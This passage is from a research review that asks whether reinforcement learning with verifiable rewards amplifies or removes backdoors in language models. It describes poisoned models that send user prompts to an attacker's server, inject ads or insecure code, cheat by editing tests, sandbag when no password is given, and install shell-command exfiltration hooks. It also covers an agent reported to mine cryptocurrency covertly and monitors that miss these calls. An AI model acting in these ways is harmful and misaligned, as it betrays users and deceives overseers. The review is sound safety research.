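Other studies found more damage. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports toxicity of 31.4% on benign prompts after GRPO-style training, compared with 17.7% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model. SFT for reasoning had a worse effect. On ethics questions, the GRPO-trained model refused 15.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned model.

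It is not clear how much of this damage GRPO caused. One of the models in that study, DeepCoder, went through SFT on reasoning examples before GRPO, according to Zhu and colleagues' list of models. Comparing it with an instruction-tuned model therefore measures the combined effect of both stages.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to use a search engine largely kept their refusals under normal conditions. But when an attack led them to search first, they made more harmful searches than the models they started from. An evaluation under normal conditions alone would have missed this change. Similarly, measuring ASR with the trigger in one position may not show how training has affected the backdoor when the trigger is in other positions.

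These studies suggest that RLVR usually damages refusals less than SFT does but can still change when the model refuses. I think this is only modest evidence about backdoors, because developers train refusals on many kinds of requests, worded in many ways, while a backdoor may depend on one short pattern.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would start from one backdoored checkpoint and train copies of it with SFT and GRPO on the same clean prompts. The starting ASR should be well below 100%, perhaps around 70%, so that either a rise or a fall would be visible. Each method would need several learning rates and several random seeds. The comparison should be between copies that improved equally on the task, rather than copies that received the same number of updates. With 1,000 triggered prompts per copy, the standard error of each ASR would be about 1.5 percentage points.

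Two further groups would help to separate the explanations. One would use SFT on correct answers the model generated before training, and the other would use SFT on correct answers it generates during training. If on-policy data protects the backdoor, the second group's ASR should stay close to GRPO's, while the first group's should fall further. If the amount of training explains Zhan and colleagues' result, the difference between SFT and GRPO should mostly disappear once their task gains are equal.

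Measuring KL divergence on the clean tasks would show whether it predicts the loss of a backdoor as well as it predicts the loss of ordinary skills. The experiment would take fairly little compute with models of the size that Zhan and colleagues used, and the pair of 14B models that Zhu and colleagues examined shows that SFT and reinforcement learning can be matched on task performance.

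## Can clean reinforcement learning amplify a dormant backdoor?

Clean reinforcement learning can amplify a dormant backdoor if the backdoor behaviour appears in the rollouts and earns more reward than the model's normal responses. Lai and colleagues started with models that almost never showed a planted behaviour and trained them with GRPO on clean data. After training, the models showed the behaviour on 40% to 98% of training prompts. This is the clearest evidence of amplification so far, although the experimental conditions strongly favoured the behaviour.

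### A planted behaviour that earns reward

The planted behaviour was a call to a server that the attacker controlled. The model used a command-line tool to send the user's prompt to the server, then used the server's answer in its reply. Because the server returned correct answers, these replies usually earned full reward. Each call revealed the whole prompt to the attacker, who could also attach other text to the server's answer.

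The team implanted the behaviour through SFT in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Afterwards, both models called the server in 0 to 0.2% of responses. The team then ran GRPO on clean questions in maths, medicine, database queries and other subjects, rewarding answers that matched the answer key.

The prompts contained only the question and did not mention any tools, so any tool calls came from the implanted behaviour. If the model wrote a command in the right format, the environment ran it, at most once per rollout. The model had no legitimate alternative to the attacker's server. An agent with a legitimate search tool might have used it to find many of the answers.

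### Results without a trigger

In the simpler version of the experiment, the poisoned examples called the server on every kind of prompt. This is a hidden behaviour but not strictly a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The call rate measures it as the share of all responses that call the server.

| Model | Call rate before GRPO | On training prompts after GRPO | On held-out prompts after GRPO |
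|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0–0.2% | near 100% | about 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–0.2% | about 98% | about 13% |

The held-out prompts came from TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions that neither training stage had used. The behaviour spread to these new kinds of question but was much less common there.

In both models, the call rate stayed low at first and then rose quickly. Lai and colleagues report that Qwen made no calls during the first 144 steps and called the server almost every time by step 300. Haiku's rate began to rise earlier, around step 40, but Haiku did not necessarily learn faster. According to the listed settings, Haiku generated 512 rollouts per step and Qwen 64, so Haiku had produced about 20,000 rollouts by step 40 and Qwen about 9,000 by step 144.

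The team repeated the Haiku experiment with three random seeds. The call rate rose sharply every time, but it reached only 40% to 65% on training prompts, and the timing varied. The replication is better evidence that the rate rises than of how far it rises. A rate of 98% may be unusually high even under these conditions.

### Results with a trigger

In the second version, the poisoned examples called the server only when the prompt contained a trigger, a formatting instruction common in multiple-choice questions. Some of the clean training prompts contained the same instruction, so GRPO could reinforce the behaviour directly.

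On held-out prompts with the trigger, Qwen's attack success rate rose from about 1% to about 30% by step 220. The false-trigger rate stayed at zero, so training strengthened the backdoor without making it less selective.

Haiku's ASR barely moved for about 50 steps and then climbed to about 73% by step 100. It is unclear whether this figure is for training or held-out prompts, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 13% to 30% for held-out prompts, which suggests it is for training prompts. Haiku's backdoor was also less selective, with a false-trigger rate of around 7%. At that rate, a sample of 50 ordinary responses would contain at least one unexpected tool call about 97% of the time, so a developer who looked for such calls would probably find one.

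The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for this version, up to 95% on prompts with the trigger. That figure appears to come from a separate comparison of possible triggers, which tested Qwen models after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. It shows that SFT alone can implant a strong backdoor, but it doesn't measure amplification.

### Did the correct answers cause the rise?

The best evidence that they did comes from another Qwen run without a trigger, in which the team tracked both accuracy and the call rate. The model already called the server about 2% of the time at the first measurement, so the behaviour was rare but not quite dormant. The last column shows the accuracy expected if every call led to a correct reply and the model's own accuracy stayed at 43% throughout.

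| Step | Call rate | Measured accuracy | Accuracy expected from calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measurement | 2% | 44% | 44% |
| 32 | 6% | 52% | 47% |
| 48 | 16% | 47% | 52% |
| 64 | 28% | 58% | 59% |
| 80 | 53% | 80% | 73% |
| 96 | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| 128 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| 144 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The measured and expected figures differ by at most seven points. All the measured percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each row probably covers a single step of 64 rollouts. The standard error would then be about 6 points when accuracy is near 50%. Calls to the server can therefore explain nearly the whole gain, and there is little evidence that the model itself got better at answering questions. Lai and colleagues reach the same conclusion because the two rates rise together.

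A developer who watched only the reward would have seen a very successful run. Accuracy on held-out questions in the main Qwen run would also have suggested success, since it rose from about 10% to about 30% while the call rate rose to about 20%.

The speed of the rise also fits the theory reasonably well. Between steps 32 and 96, the log-odds of a call grew by about 0.065 per step, close to the constant gain that the simpler learning equation assumes. If the listed settings apply to this run, it had a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.04 is too weak to hold back a behaviour that raises average reward by about 0.55.

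In the main Qwen run, the measured average advantage was much higher for responses with a call than for responses without one, and it peaked near 0.9. The GRPO formula gives a similar value. In a group of four, a correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 if the other three are wrong, 1 if one of them is correct, 0.58 if two are correct and 0 if all three are correct. If the other rollouts are correct 43% of the time, the average is about 0.92.

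The paper's account of the timing is less satisfactory. Lai and colleagues say that the difference in advantage opened around step 80, well before the call rate rose, and they treat this order as their causal evidence. But according to the main text, the call rate was exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, so at step 80 there would have been no calls whose advantages could be averaged.

The conflict may arise because the team logged the call rate at intervals and missed a few early calls, or because the two figures come from different runs. Rounding does not explain it, since a single call among 64 rollouts would appear as 1.6%, and neither does smoothing, since the advantage curve averages over only five steps. Until the conflict is resolved, the timing adds little support to the case.

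The most direct test would be to change the server's answers. If correct answers cause the amplification, training should make the model call a server that is usually wrong less often, and should have no steady effect on calls to one that is right only as often as the model itself. Lai and colleagues ran neither version, but they predict that training would suppress a behaviour that lowers the reward.

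Such a test would also rule out other explanations. For example, a model that calls the server gets a second turn to write its answer, which might help a little whatever the server returns. That seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 44% to 97%, so the server's correct answers are very probably the main cause. The missing test matters more for servers that are only slightly better than the model, where small side benefits of a call could determine the outcome.

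### A weaker implant did not grow

Lai and colleagues also ran the same 600 steps of GRPO on a second Qwen checkpoint, which had been trained on the same clean data but less poison. The call rate did not rise. They conclude that an implant needs a minimum strength for clean reinforcement learning to amplify it.

The simplest explanation is sampling. GRPO can reinforce a call only if a rollout contains one, and 600 steps of 64 rollouts make 38,400 in total. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would probably not have appeared among them. The rare switch from key to hammer did not become more common for the same reason.

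If this explanation is right, the threshold depends on the length of the training run as well as on the implant. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would appear about 50 times in a run of 5.3 million rollouts, like that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, if every prompt could elicit it. It is unknown whether 50 scattered cases would be enough to start amplification. The failed run is also a single example, and the three Haiku seeds show how much the timing can vary.

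An ordinary test before reinforcement learning would usually not show whether the behaviour occurs at a rate of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, although training might amplify it in one case and not the other.

### More varied training data

The gap between training and held-out prompts shrank when the team expanded the training questions from five datasets to seven. The additions were Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level maths problems. In most configurations, models trained on the larger set called the server much more often on held-out questions and answered more of them correctly.

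Lai and colleagues attribute this to variety, which agrees with Apollo Research's prediction about more varied training. However, the two added datasets were also harder. A model that can rarely solve a problem alone gains more from a call, so difficulty could have produced some or all of the effect. Separating variety from difficulty would require adding datasets that are as hard as the original five.

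If variety is the cause, the low held-out rates in the main experiments may understate the risk for commercial models, whose developers train them on far more than seven kinds of task. The comparison used a different trigger from the main experiments. The authors expect that this did not affect the result, but they have not shown it.

### Text that arrives with a correct answer

The server could also change how the model behaves when it makes no call. In one experiment with Qwen, the server's correct answers included a recommendation for Bambu Lab 3D printers and an instruction to copy it. The team tested the model on 103 held-out questions about which 3D printer to buy. Mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68% by step 380, while mentions of Creality, the brand the model had favoured, fell from 64% to 21%.

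The advertisement earned no reward, and training updates the model only on text the model writes, not on text a tool returns. But once the model had copied the advertisement into its reply, the advertisement was part of a rollout with a correct answer. The update therefore reinforced it along with the answer, as it would reinforce the teapot model's sentence about penguins.

A second experiment replaced the advertisement with insecure code. The server added a programming question and an answer containing a shell-injection vulnerability, which can let whoever controls an input run their own commands. The team tested the models on 300 held-out coding prompts and counted only responses in which the model did not call the server, so any insecure code came from the model itself.

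| Model | Poisoning during SFT | Insecure code at start of GRPO | At end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Low | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | Medium | 6% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | High | 6% | 72% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Low | 10% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | Medium | 8% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | High | 12% | 22% |

The unpoisoned Qwen model, which served as a control, went through the same GRPO but never called the server, so it never received the insecure code. Its rate stayed at 2%, which shows that reinforcement learning alone did not make the code less secure. The evidence for Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, is weaker because its rates rose by only 8 to 10 points and the experiment had no unpoisoned Nemotron for comparison.

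These results mean that blocking the server after release would not undo all the damage, because by then the preference or vulnerability is in the weights and appears on ordinary questions.

The advertising experiment failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model still called the server, but it refused to copy the recommendation and sometimes told the user that something was trying to make it advertise a product. Lai and colleagues credit its safety training. This protection seems narrow, since it depends on the model recognising the added text as suspicious, and the team did not try the insecure code on Haiku. The protection also did not stop Haiku from sending prompts to the server in the other experiments.

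OpenAI has described a similar, unintended spread. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for that personality tended to score replies with creature words above other replies to the same problem. As these words became more common in replies with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it.

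OpenAI's reward directly favoured the creature words, whereas the advertisement and the insecure code only accompanied correct answers. But in both cases the model carried what it learned in one setting into others. OpenAI also found creature words in the SFT data for a later model and warns of a feedback loop in which developers strengthen the tendency by reusing a model's rollouts as SFT examples. Insecure code could spread to later models in the same way.

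### How favourable were the conditions?

A real attacker's server would probably be less accurate than the one Lai and colleagues used. They built theirs from the published answers to their datasets, and it covered every question in training and in the held-out tests. They did this deliberately, to study the training dynamics without variation in answer quality. They also set up Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, to handle questions the server did not recognise, but they never tested this arrangement because the server covered every question.

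A server that was right 60% of the time would have raised Qwen's average reward by about 0.17 instead of 0.55. An attacker would also have to know roughly which questions the developer uses. Many developers train on public datasets, but developers who use private ones would be harder to target.

The listed settings also limit Qwen's responses to 640 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so this limit may have reduced Qwen's unaided accuracy and made the server look more useful than it would in a normal run.

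Finally, the calls required an open network connection during training. Lai and colleagues argue that this is realistic, citing ROME, an agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission during training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

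Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI will no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training. Without a connection, a call in this experiment would have returned nothing, so training would not have reinforced it.

Detection from transcripts was poor. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged none of the calls in a sample of Haiku's rollouts. A language model flagged 22 responses as suspicious, but only one contained such a call. Lai and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor tool use during and after reinforcement learning, and to repeat safety tests on the trained model instead of relying on tests of the earlier checkpoint.

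Both pieces of advice are sensible, but a test after training will reveal an amplified backdoor only if some of the test prompts contain the trigger. Network traffic logs record every call during training, whether or not anyone knows the trigger. Security alarms based on network traffic revealed ROME's behaviour.

### Shortcuts that need no outside server

Cutting off the internet would not stop reinforcement learning from amplifying a behaviour that earns reward using only the training environment. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied such a behaviour in *Countdown-Code*. Their models had to complete a short program that combined given numbers into a target number, as in the television game Countdown. The models could also edit the file that tested the program. The reward depended on whether the test passed, so a model could earn it by solving the problem or by tampering with the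 program file or the test file.

The cheating got into the SFT data by accident. The team generated the examples with OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and kept every example that passed the test. About 1.2% of the resulting 15,599 examples contained cheating.

After SFT, the models almost never cheated. GRPO raised the cheating rate within 100 steps in most of the larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exceeded 96% when it always picked the most likely next token, but its rate was 85% with ordinary random sampling.

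As a control, the team removed the cheating examples from the SFT data and ran the same GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model learned to solve about 78% of the problems honestly. The rare examples were therefore necessary for this model to learn to cheat, at least within that amount of training. They are not always necessary, since two of eight models that skipped SFT and went straight to GRPO also learned to cheat.

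The examples also seem to have shaped how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two that learned to cheat without examples, changed the target number instead. This difference would be expected if reinforcement learning strengthened a specific implanted behaviour in the first model and produced a new one in the second, but it is only suggestive because the models also differ in size.

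As in the server experiments, the strength of the implant affected the result. In three smaller models, a higher share of cheating examples in the SFT data made cheating appear earlier, and in two of them it also led to a higher final rate. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, although a model of similar size did after training on the same SFT data. The reason is not known.

Khalifa and colleagues did not study a backdoor, since the cheating had no trigger and no attacker. Their result still makes the findings about the server more credible, because a different team found the same pattern in a different task, with a shortcut that did not rely on perfect answers from outside. In their experiment, though, the rising reward hid a loss of ability, as some models stopped producing correct solutions they could previously find.

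### Reading about a flaw in the reward

An older experiment suggests that a model may not need examples of a behaviour to learn it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on descriptions of invented chatbots. The training data included 300 different descriptions of one chatbot, Pangolin, as answering in German, but no examples of it doing so.

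The team then applied reinforcement learning with PPO. The prompts asked in English how Pangolin would review a film. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more for being in German. The prompts never mentioned German. This bonus was a deliberate flaw in the reward, and the descriptions of Pangolin were the only hint of it.

| | Had read about Pangolin | Had not |
|---|---|---|
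| Replies in German after training | 88% | German never caught on |
| Average reward | 9.16 | 0.95 |

Each column averages 50 runs. The control models had the same SFT data without the descriptions of Pangolin, so their data differed by less than 10%. They learned to write more positive reviews and never found the larger reward. Descriptions in a model's training data can therefore determine which of two strategies reinforcement learning finds.

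After training, the models also used German somewhat more often when asked to reply as other chatbots, including one that spoke Spanish in the descriptions. This effect was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin, so most of what the models learned stayed tied to the name in the prompt, much as a backdoor stays tied to its trigger.

This was an easier case than a dormant backdoor, partly because the bonus for German was ten times the highest reward available otherwise. The behaviour may also not have been very rare at the start. In a related test with a different prompt, Berglund and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B answered as Pangolin in German about 9% of the time before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, a batch of 100 rollouts would contain about nine German replies for training to reinforce.

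## When does reinforcement learning weaken or remove a backdoor?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning should weaken a backdoor when its behaviour appears in training rollouts and earns less reward than the model's other responses to the same prompts. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to perform badly on ordinary prompts and then rewarded correct answers, which often restored most of the lost performance. Backdoors with a rare trigger seldom meet these conditions, and no published experiment appears to show RLVR on ordinary tasks removing a strong one.

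### Why ordinary training rarely penalises a backdoor

A behaviour can lose reward only in rollouts where it occurs, and a backdoor behaviour usually occurs only when the trigger is present. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. If one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, the run would include about 33 triggered questions. In the earlier example with constant learning speed, the ASR took 88 steps to fall from 90% to 10% with the trigger in every prompt. At 32 prompts per step, that is about 2,800 triggered prompts, or 85 times as many as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The learning speed in that example was arbitrary, but a trigger chosen to be an unusual string would probably not appear in the training questions at all.

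Even if the trigger is common, reinforcement learning weakens the backdoor only if the backdoor behaviour lowers the reward. Writing gibberish instead of an answer would lower it, but the data leak in Boisvert and colleagues' shop would not, as long as the agent still completed the task.

Some harmful acts may slightly lower the model's success rate, for example by using up one of a limited number of tool calls. If an act lowers the success rate from 50% to 48%, and the KL coefficient is 0.04 as in *DeepSeekMath*, the idealised equilibrium from the theory would reduce an ASR of 90% only to about 85%. Such a small drop in success may therefore barely weaken the backdoor, even if the trigger appears in every prompt.

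However, a backdoor can survive without a KL penalty. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoored coding agents with GRPO, using a program to score each attempt. They left out the KL penalty because anchoring the agents to the earlier checkpoint would have held back the recovery of their coding ability. The agents got better at their tasks, and the attack success rate barely changed.

### Password-locked models

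*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of an outcome reward overcoming an implanted behaviour. The paper examines whether further training can reveal abilities that a model hides during safety tests. The researchers trained language models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, for example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model.

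The team then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems and explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. Two methods worked well on some of these tasks:

- In expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems once each and then trained on its 64 best attempts. The team repeated this 50 times.
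- In iterated direct preference optimization (DPO), the model made two attempts at each of about 1,100 problems and learned to prefer the correct one when only one was correct. The team repeated this 12 times.

Neither method is GRPO, and the team had difficulty getting PPO to work. But both methods reinforce a model's successful attempts and judge success only by the answer, so the results are relevant to RLVR.

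Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code explanations if the weak model was good enough. On maths, a model that imitated the 1-billion-parameter model rarely found a correct solution, so reinforcement learning worked less well. When the team locked a model to output random tokens, the training failed because there was nothing useful to reinforce.

Expert iteration needs at least a few correct attempts to learn from. If 1% of attempts are correct, a round of 640 contains about six correct ones. The 64 attempts selected for training include all six, so correct answers make up about 10% of the training data instead of 1%. If only one attempt in 100,000 is correct, nearly every round contains none, and the model trains on a random selection of its own mistakes. GRPO also has no correct answers to reinforce when every rollout in a group fails.

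When Greenblatt and colleagues first gave the locked models supervised training on a few examples of middling quality, reinforcement learning often reached high performance in fewer steps. Rewards that gave partial credit also sped up learning somewhat. For code, though, the partial credit was based on another language model's ratings, and performance eventually declined because the highest-rated code was not always correct.

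In a variation closer to a backdoor, the team replaced the password with a problem format. They trained a model to solve maths problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation, so the Spanish format acted like a trigger for poor performance. Reinforcement learning on only the Spanish problems then worked roughly as well as it had with an ordinary password. This supports the theory's prediction for a trigger that is present in training and a behaviour that lowers the reward. But every training prompt contained the trigger, which would be very unusual for a real backdoor.

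### Later work on deliberate underperformance

Later studies suggest that some of these locks are easy to undo. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another tried to identify which were underperforming. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on cybersecurity challenges.

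Supervised fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored both models' performance on that task. Oak's success rate on the cybersecurity challenges rose by about 35 percentage points, but the password alone had raised it by only 13, so some of the gain was probably ordinary learning. Honest models also sometimes improved after the same training, so it was hard to tell from an improvement whether a model had been hiding an ability.

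Training on a different task was less reliable. It often restored Cedar's performance, but it did not work on models that underperform selectively, like Oak. A developer would face the same problem if they trained an inherited model on maths and its backdoor activated only on customer records. The training was supervised, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward alone would have restored either model's performance.

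*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that training may not be necessary to unlock password-locked models. It reports recovering 94% to 101% of the performance gap in eleven such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by adjusting their internal activity. The method was less reliable on coding tasks, where one general-purpose model recovered little. Still, the results suggest that many password locks leave the underlying ability intact and suppress it through a fairly simple mechanism. Success at unlocking these models may therefore overstate how easily training would remove other hidden behaviours.

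Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models fine-tuned to underperform selectively can also resist this kind of training.

### How a password lock differs from a rare trigger

A password-locked model underperforms without the password, so ordinary training prompts expose the unwanted behaviour. But a model with a rare-trigger backdoor behaves normally on those prompts.

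| | Password-locked model | Model with a rare-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| When the unwanted behaviour appears | When the password is absent | When the trigger is present |
| How often it appears in ordinary training | Almost always | Almost never |
| Its effect on an outcome reward | Lowers it | Depends on the behaviour |
| What training has to reinforce | Correct answers to ordinary prompts | Normal responses to triggered prompts |

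The advantage disappears if the lock is reversed. Taylor and colleagues note that a model could instead underperform only when a hidden trigger is present. The model would then already perform normally on prompts without the trigger, so RLVR on those prompts would put no direct pressure on the hidden behaviour.

Greenblatt and colleagues also measure success differently from someone trying to remove a backdoor. They succeed if the model performs well without the password, whether or not it still recognises the password. A backdoored model already performs well without its trigger, so removing the backdoor requires changing how the model responds to the trigger.

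The way an attacker implants a behaviour may also matter. In a small artificial task, models that had learned the password lock during pretraining needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through fine-tuning. The models had only 18 million parameters, and they were unlocked with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that a backdoor from pretraining may be harder to remove than one from SFT.

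### Rewarding a model for naming its own trigger

Developers could instead use reinforcement learning to target the backdoor itself. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to guess their own triggers, then used the guesses to remove the backdoors. They call a model's ability to name its trigger "backdoor self-awareness", but to succeed in the experiments, a model only has to produce the right text when asked.

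Backdoored models are usually bad at producing their trigger when asked about the behaviour it causes, because they learn to produce the behaviour when they see the trigger. Shen and colleagues therefore began with reversal training, in which each SFT example also appears backwards, so the model sees a response and has to generate the prompt that led to it. For the poisoned examples, that prompt includes the trigger.

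Reversal training alone did not enable the two tested models to guess the trigger accurately. The best of 200 guesses per prompt had an average overlap with the true trigger of only 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. But reversal training seems to have been necessary, because reinforcement learning did not work well in a model that had not received it.

The team then used GRPO. The prompt explained what a backdoor is, described the harmful behaviour and asked the model to propose a trigger. To score a proposal, the team added it to ten prompts and gave these to a frozen copy of the backdoored model. The reward combined the share of the ten responses that showed the harmful behaviour with a preference for short triggers:

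reward = (success rate + success rate × length score) / 2

The length score is 1 for a single token, falls gradually to about 0.5 at 20 tokens and then drops quickly towards zero. If a five-token proposal causes the behaviour on eight of ten prompts, its success rate is 0.8 and its length score is 0.9, so its reward is (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) / 2, or 0.76. A proposal that never causes the behaviour has a reward of zero, however short it is.

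Good guesses were at first too rare for ordinary GRPO to learn from them easily, so the team saved promising guesses and reused them in later steps. In a comparison run without this memory, the correct trigger appeared 13 times, but the average reward levelled off at around 0.3 and the model never settled on the trigger. Thirteen scattered successes were too few in this run, which is relevant to the earlier question of how many are enough to amplify a dormant backdoor, though the task here was very different.

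With the full method, the average reward rose from near zero to between 0.7 and 0.9. The best of five guesses had an average overlap of about 0.54 to 1 with the true trigger, compared with at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning. The lowest overlap came from a model whose trigger was a character repeated ten times; it proposed five repetitions, which also worked. The reward rose suddenly in four of the five backdoored models and more gradually in the one that wrote insecure code, because many other phrases besides the trigger also led that model to write vulnerable programs.

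### Using the recovered trigger to remove the backdoor

Shen and colleagues found the triggers with reinforcement learning but removed the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning. They added the five most promising trigger guesses for each model to prompts and paired these prompts with safe responses. They then mixed about 1,000 such examples into the original training data and trained the model again. The table compares the resulting ASR with the ASR after the same procedure using guesses from before reinforcement learning.

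| Backdoor behaviour | ASR before removal | After removal with earlier guesses | After removal with guesses from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 79.4% | 71.5% | 4.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests, learned from harmless examples | 67.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring limits set by the system prompt | 85.4% | 86.5% | 4.9% |
| Writing gibberish | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0% |

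The difference between the last two columns is good evidence that finding accurate triggers mattered. Training on more safe examples with poorly guessed triggers did little in most cases. The true rate for insecure code could be almost 3% rather than the measured 0%, because the test appears to have used only 110 prompts, judging by the reported percentages.

Removal hardly changed general knowledge scores, but it had some side effects. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes a check for excessive refusals, the score for the model with the second backdoor in the table fell from 86.8% to 70.4%. Alternatively, developers can leave the backdoored model unchanged and use the recovered triggers to help a separate model screen incoming prompts. This approach classified 89% to 100% of test prompts correctly.

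Unlike ordinary RLVR, the method requires the developer to know what harmful behaviour to look for and have a way to recognise it. A reward based on detecting gibberish would not find a trigger for stealing credentials. The developer must also ask the model for triggers during training and test its answers, whereas RLVR on maths rewards only correct solutions.

The need for the original training data may be an even greater obstacle. Reversal training used the poisoned examples, although nobody had to identify which examples were poisoned. Shen and colleagues mainly study the case where a company fine-tunes a model on data from untrustworthy users and so has these examples. A company that downloads a finished checkpoint usually would not have them, and it is unclear how well the method would work without them.

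### The closest results to removal by reinforcement learning

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports the largest drop in ASR after clean reinforcement learning. Its backdoor made models comply with harmful requests when a particular phrase was present, and its ASR was above 90% after SFT. Clean training with PPO reduced the ASR to near zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

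However, the reward came from a model of human preferences for harmless replies, the kind of training that *Sleeper Agents* tested, rather than from a check on correct answers. The training prompts also came from a dataset about harmlessness, so they probably resembled the harmful requests in the test. Learning to refuse such requests could carry over to prompts that contain the trigger phrase. Training on maths would not teach this. Clean DPO also reduced the ASR to near zero, so the result did not depend on reinforcement learning.

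The paper describes the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. Its main evidence is that poisoning the SFT data and the reward model together produced a strong backdoor, even though poisoning either one alone had little effect. But in the combined runs, the poisoned reward could reinforce the backdoor from the start of PPO, so the runs do not show that a backdoor was still present after clean PPO had suppressed it. Testing that would require starting from the cleaned model and checking whether the behaviour emerged more easily than in a model that had never had the backdoor.

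Evidence from rewards for correct answers is much less encouraging. *Thought Purity* (Xue, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks in which examples in the system prompt teach a model to reason wrongly when it sees a trigger. The attack is in the prompt, so it is not a backdoor in the weights. In one version of the experiment, the team used GRPO to train three 8-billion-parameter models on four reasoning datasets, rewarding only correct answers. The attack success rate rose in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and fell in the other three, by at most 5.5 percentage points.

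In all twelve combinations, adding a reward for marking suspicious triggers and harmful reasoning gave a lower attack success rate than rewarding only the answer. Most of the improvements over the original models were modest, though one rate fell from 68% to 23%. It is unclear whether the answer-only training included prompts with the attack. If it didn't, the lower rates may be partly or entirely due to training on those prompts rather than to the extra reward.

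Plain RLVR left backdoors in the weights almost unchanged or eroded them modestly. In Hu and colleagues' 4B models, for example, ASR fell from 13.1% after SFT to 10.5% after GRPO. One of their smaller models lost more than half of its ASR per response, but it started at only 5.2%. Lai and colleagues' weak implant failed to grow, but this isn't evidence of erosion either, because the behaviour was already too rare for a fall to be measured.

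A backdoor that produces gibberish would suit a direct test, since gibberish earns no reward on a maths problem. The training prompts would need to include the trigger, and the attack success rate would have to start below the 100% measured in Shen and colleagues' gibberish model, so that some rollouts could earn a reward.

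## Do these findings carry over to large-scale training of reasoning models?

No published experiment has tracked a backdoor through a full-length RLVR run on a large reasoning model. The closest one, by Syros and colleagues, used reasoning models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their backdoors survived GRPO almost unchanged, but training lasted at most 22 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

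### Coding agents that reason before they act

Syros and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which write out their reasoning before they use a tool. The trigger is in something the agent reads while working, such as a file. In the version that went through reinforcement learning, after reading the trigger, the agent installs a hook that sends the user's later shell commands to the attacker. The agent then continues its task.

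Implanting the backdoor through SFT made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the team used GRPO to restore their coding performance. Each GRPO step covered eight tasks with eight rollouts per task. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks, one of terminal tasks and one of 500 real software issues.

| Model | Checkpoint | Terminal tasks | Software issues | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original model | 31.0 | 42.9 | |
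| 4B | After SFT | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B | After 6 GRPO steps | 27.4 | 39.6 | 95.5% |
| 4B | After 12 GRPO steps | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original model | 40.9 | 54.3 | |
| 9B | After SFT | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
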